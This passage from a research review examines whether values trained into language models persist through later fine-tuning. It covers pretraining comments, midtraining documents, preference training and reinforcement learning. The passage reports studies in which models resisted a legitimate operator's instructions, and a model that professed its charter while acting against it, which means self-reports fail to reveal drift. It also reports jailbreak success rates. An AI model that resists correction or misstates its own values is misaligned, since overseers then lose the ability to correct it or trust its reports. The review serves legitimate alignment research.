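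However, a model trained on extra texts about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training. Adding such texts in other ways did raise misalignment after post-training. Pretraining data can therefore have a lasting effect opposite to the behaviour it describes.

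Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, also tested a further stage after post-training. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents. Each comment evaluated the preceding text against a written constitution. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models, only in its final part (midtraining) for others, and never for the rest. They then trained all the models on the same 300,000 conversations, a tenth of which concerned safety.

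The models that had seen the comments from the start followed the constitution best and chose the risky option least often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Comments added only in midtraining did not help with the dilemmas, but they gave at least as much protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

The early comments had an effect that post-training data alone could not explain. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, a model with early comments still cited that article 21% as often as after full post-training, while a model without comments never cited it. But the advantage on the dilemmas appeared only if the post-training conversations expressed the same persona as the comments. A value learned in pretraining may therefore not show in a model's behavior unless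 a later stage elicits it.

Minder and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 60,000 chemistry samples. Scores on the constitution and the dilemmas fell for all of them, but the models with early comments still scored higher than the others. Refusals held up less well, with the success rate of attacks on a set of harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Early comments gave no clear protection against these attacks.

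The researchers conclude, partly from other experiments in which they disabled refusals directly, that values sit deeper than refusals. This may be right, but they measured the two differently. The value tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to given options. In the refusal tests, an attack counts as successful if any of five answers is harmful, so the success rate can be much higher than the share of harmful answers. If the five answers are independent and every request is equally hard to refuse, a success rate of 20% means that about 4% of answers are harmful, and 60% means about 17%.

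The chemistry training also left the models unable to answer with a single letter, so the researchers scored the value tests differently for those runs. Part of the measured fall in values may come from the change in scoring. Comparing the models with each other after chemistry training is more reliable, since the same scoring applied to all of them.

### Replay as a remedy

In a second version of the chemistry stage, Minder and colleagues mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training data. The attack success rate was then about 2% for every model, including those never trained on the comments. The safety examples made up less than 5% of the training examples but prevented nearly all of the measured loss of refusals. This is what one would expect if refusals had weakened because nothing in the chemistry data maintained them, since replaying safety examples supplies the missing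 restoring force.

Because the examples were in the mixture throughout, the experiment shows that they can prevent the loss of refusal behavior, not that they can restore it. It also doesn't show how much of that behavior the 3,000 examples preserved and how much they taught anew. In the original post-training, a safety share of about 5% gave most of the protection that larger shares did, so teaching refusals seems to take little safety data. Training a model that had never learned to refuse on the same chemistry mixture would help distinguish preservation from new learning.

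Replay also restored most of the lost performance on the constitution and the dilemmas, although the replayed examples were safety conversations. This could mean that replay protects related values too, or that the conversations helped the models keep their ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Later data that leave a value out

The choice of baseline is especially important in two studies of compassion for animals, a value that ordinary post-training data seldom address. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making. A second copy trained on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Both then trained on general instructions unrelated to animals. A 26-question test gave these scores:

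| Unrelated samples after the compassion training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage shrank from 36 points to half a point. But the second copy's score rose as it trained on data unrelated to animals, so the test must also measure general skill at answering questions. The initial advantage is hard to attribute to the format because the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

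How much compassion remained at the end depends on what a model without the training would score. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that a base model scored 10%, and 17% to 20% after ordinary fine-tuning. In another experiment, a model they trained on documents about urban density scored 45%. A final score of 52% would mean that much of the value survived if the baseline is 20%, but little if it is 45%. Their standard error of about 0.3 points doesn't resolve this, because it comes from asking the same 26 questions 30 times.

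Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether the subject of the later data matters. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 compassion documents, then fine-tuned copies of it on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or coding. On 30 English questions, the score fell from 60.2% to 35.7% after the helpfulness data and was 65.2% after the coding data.

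Seawell and colleagues also express these changes as effect sizes, which divide the average fall by the standard deviation of the falls across questions. The effect size was 1.12 for helpfulness, a large and statistically clear loss. For coding it was −0.19, a small gain that could easily be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 15.

They suggest that helpfulness data compete with compassion for the same internal representations, while coding data mostly use others. But the helpfulness data may instead have damaged the model generally. The control questions check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly can't suffer, and the score on them fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training but rose to 78% after coding training. Two of 20 sampled answers from the helpfulness model were also partly incoherent.

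Coding data didn't always preserve the value. When Seawell and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples, the score fell to 30.3% with coding tasks and 15.4% with helpfulness tasks. The two kinds of task used different reward models, so the gap between them might not come from the subject matter. The study also didn't test a third subject, so we can't tell whether coding protects the value or these helpfulness datasets erode it.

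A broader test of moral reasoning also gave unstable results. On its 67 English questions, the supervised coding model scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness model in one evaluation and 2.8 points higher in another. The larger gap is weak evidence until someone explains why the two evaluations differ.

### A few examples that contradict a value

The later data in these experiments mostly didn't involve the value. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a small part of the data conflicts with it. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about an invented charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship. In every example, the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice.

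When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit chose the most profitable option 92% of the time. Both were fine-tuned on the same data, so the documents determined how each model generalized from it.

The researchers then replaced 164 (2%) of the fine-tuning examples with cases where the correct answer was the profitable choice and the charter required a different one. The share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The reverse experiment lowered the profit-trained model's share of profitable choices from 92% to 46%.

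Fewer than 100,000 tokens can override 190 million because training on the 190 million has ended, so they no longer produce gradients that would oppose the change. With the original examples, both motives fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, so the loss is the same for both and the model keeps the one it started with. This resembles a neutral direction in a dynamical system. The 164 examples break the tie because a model that always follows the charter gets them wrong.

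The model could still describe the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. In a related reinforcement learning experiment, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose profit.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining can instil rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. They fine-tuned models on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. For the other two, which only the midtraining documents covered, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two rules without examples of models following them.

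### Values set during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances through two stages of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, asked them 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

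Supervised fine-tuning changed stances quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and that probability was near its peak after 9% of the steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

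Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training rarely changes these stances, but some of the changes they measured are fairly large. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.27 with the SimPO method and by 0.20 with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, but by only 0.01 with DPO.

The preferred and rejected answers in ordinary preference data usually express nearly the same values, so training on them provides little signal for changing a model's stances. When the researchers built pairs that clearly differed in values, preference training did change the model's stances, and the size of the change depended on the method. The earlier stability was therefore due in large part to training data that did not favor different values.

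Reinforcement learning can also instil values that resist harmful training, according to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. The team, at OpenAI, used a training mixture in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned the resulting model on bad medical advice and did the same to a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. All scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores better:

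| Test | Fall without prior reinforcement learning | Fall after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's written specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving medical advice, so the harmful training worked on both. Its effects spread far less to other subjects in the model that had been through reinforcement learning. This is more informative than a smaller fall on every test, which could have meant only that the model learned more slowly.

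The comparison doesn't show that rewarding good traits caused the resistance, because only one of the two models had been through reinforcement learning at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that large amounts of reinforcement learning might entrench behaviour in general. Most of their other experiments used a better baseline, a model with the same amount of reinforcement learning but without the 5% of special data. Fine-tuning that model on the same bad advice would test whether reinforcement learning produces the resistance without the special data. If the model were equally resistant, reinforcement learning could entrench bad behaviour as well as good.

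Another possibility, suggested by Kaplan's findings, is that reinforcement learning hid some of the drift by making the model reason more before answering. Testing both models with reasoning off would check this.

Baines and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also weaken a value from an earlier stage. They trained a Gemma model on tasks in which the charter and profit agreed. The charter documents raised the share of choices that followed the charter by 34 points when this training used supervised examples, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The reward never favoured the charter over profit in those tasks, whereas the OpenAI team rewarded the traits it wanted to keep. Reinforcement learning may entrench what it rewards without protecting values from earlier stages.

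The persistence of trained-in values can be undesirable. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) describes models that kept to a trained-in decision even when a legitimate operator instructed them otherwise. LoRA fine-tuning didn't reliably reduce this resistance and sometimes increased it.

### Drift between released versions

Developers' own comparisons of released models show how values change across versions, but not whether a value survived a particular training stage. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that scores for beneficial traits improved from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and then to GPT-5.5 Thinking, though openness to correction and transparency about the model's own reasoning remained relatively weak. Successive releases can differ in pretraining, post-training and size, so an improvement might come from teaching the traits again rather than preserving them.

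Outside researchers have seen less steady changes. Kaplan recounts that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. When they asked the same version the same questions twice, its answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan notes that none of the outside studies he reviewed gives the smallest change it could have detected. Outsiders also can't tell whether a change came from new training or from new instructions given to the model.

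### What differs between the studies

| Study | Stage that instilled the value | Amount of value training | Later training | Value after the later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Pretraining | Comments in 10% of documents | 60,000 chemistry samples | Lead on value tests kept, refusals weakened |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Extra training on documents | About 2,500 documents | 5,000 general instructions | Advantage over question-and-answer training gone |
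| Seawell and colleagues | Midtraining | 3,000 documents | 5,000 helpfulness or coding examples | Lower after helpfulness data, no clear change after coding |
| Baines and colleagues | Midtraining | 190 million tokens | 8,192 examples, 2% of them contradicting the value | Mostly overridden |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 5% of the training mixture | Bad medical advice | Mostly kept outside medicine |

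It is hard to rank the stages by how well their values lasted, because the studies also used different amounts of value training. Minder and colleagues inserted comments into about 50 million documents, while the animal studies used a few thousand. The models ranged from 3 billion parameters to about 110 billion. The later data conflicted with the value in some studies and was unrelated to it in others. The number of samples is also a poor measure of how strongly they changed a model, because learning rates and training methods differed.

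Minder and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of stages because they gave models the same comments either throughout pretraining or only near its end. Models given the comments throughout did better on the value tests, and their advantage on the dilemmas was about 4 points for a smaller model and 19 for a larger one. The larger model also had five times as much pretraining data, so size alone may not explain the difference.

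Placing safety training earlier did not improve resistance to jailbreaks. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protected refusals more when it came last. Refusals may depend more on recent training than broader values do, or the multiple-choice tests may have been less sensitive to damage than the jailbreak tests. Scoring values and refusals in freely written answers, before and after the same later stage, would help decide between these explanations.
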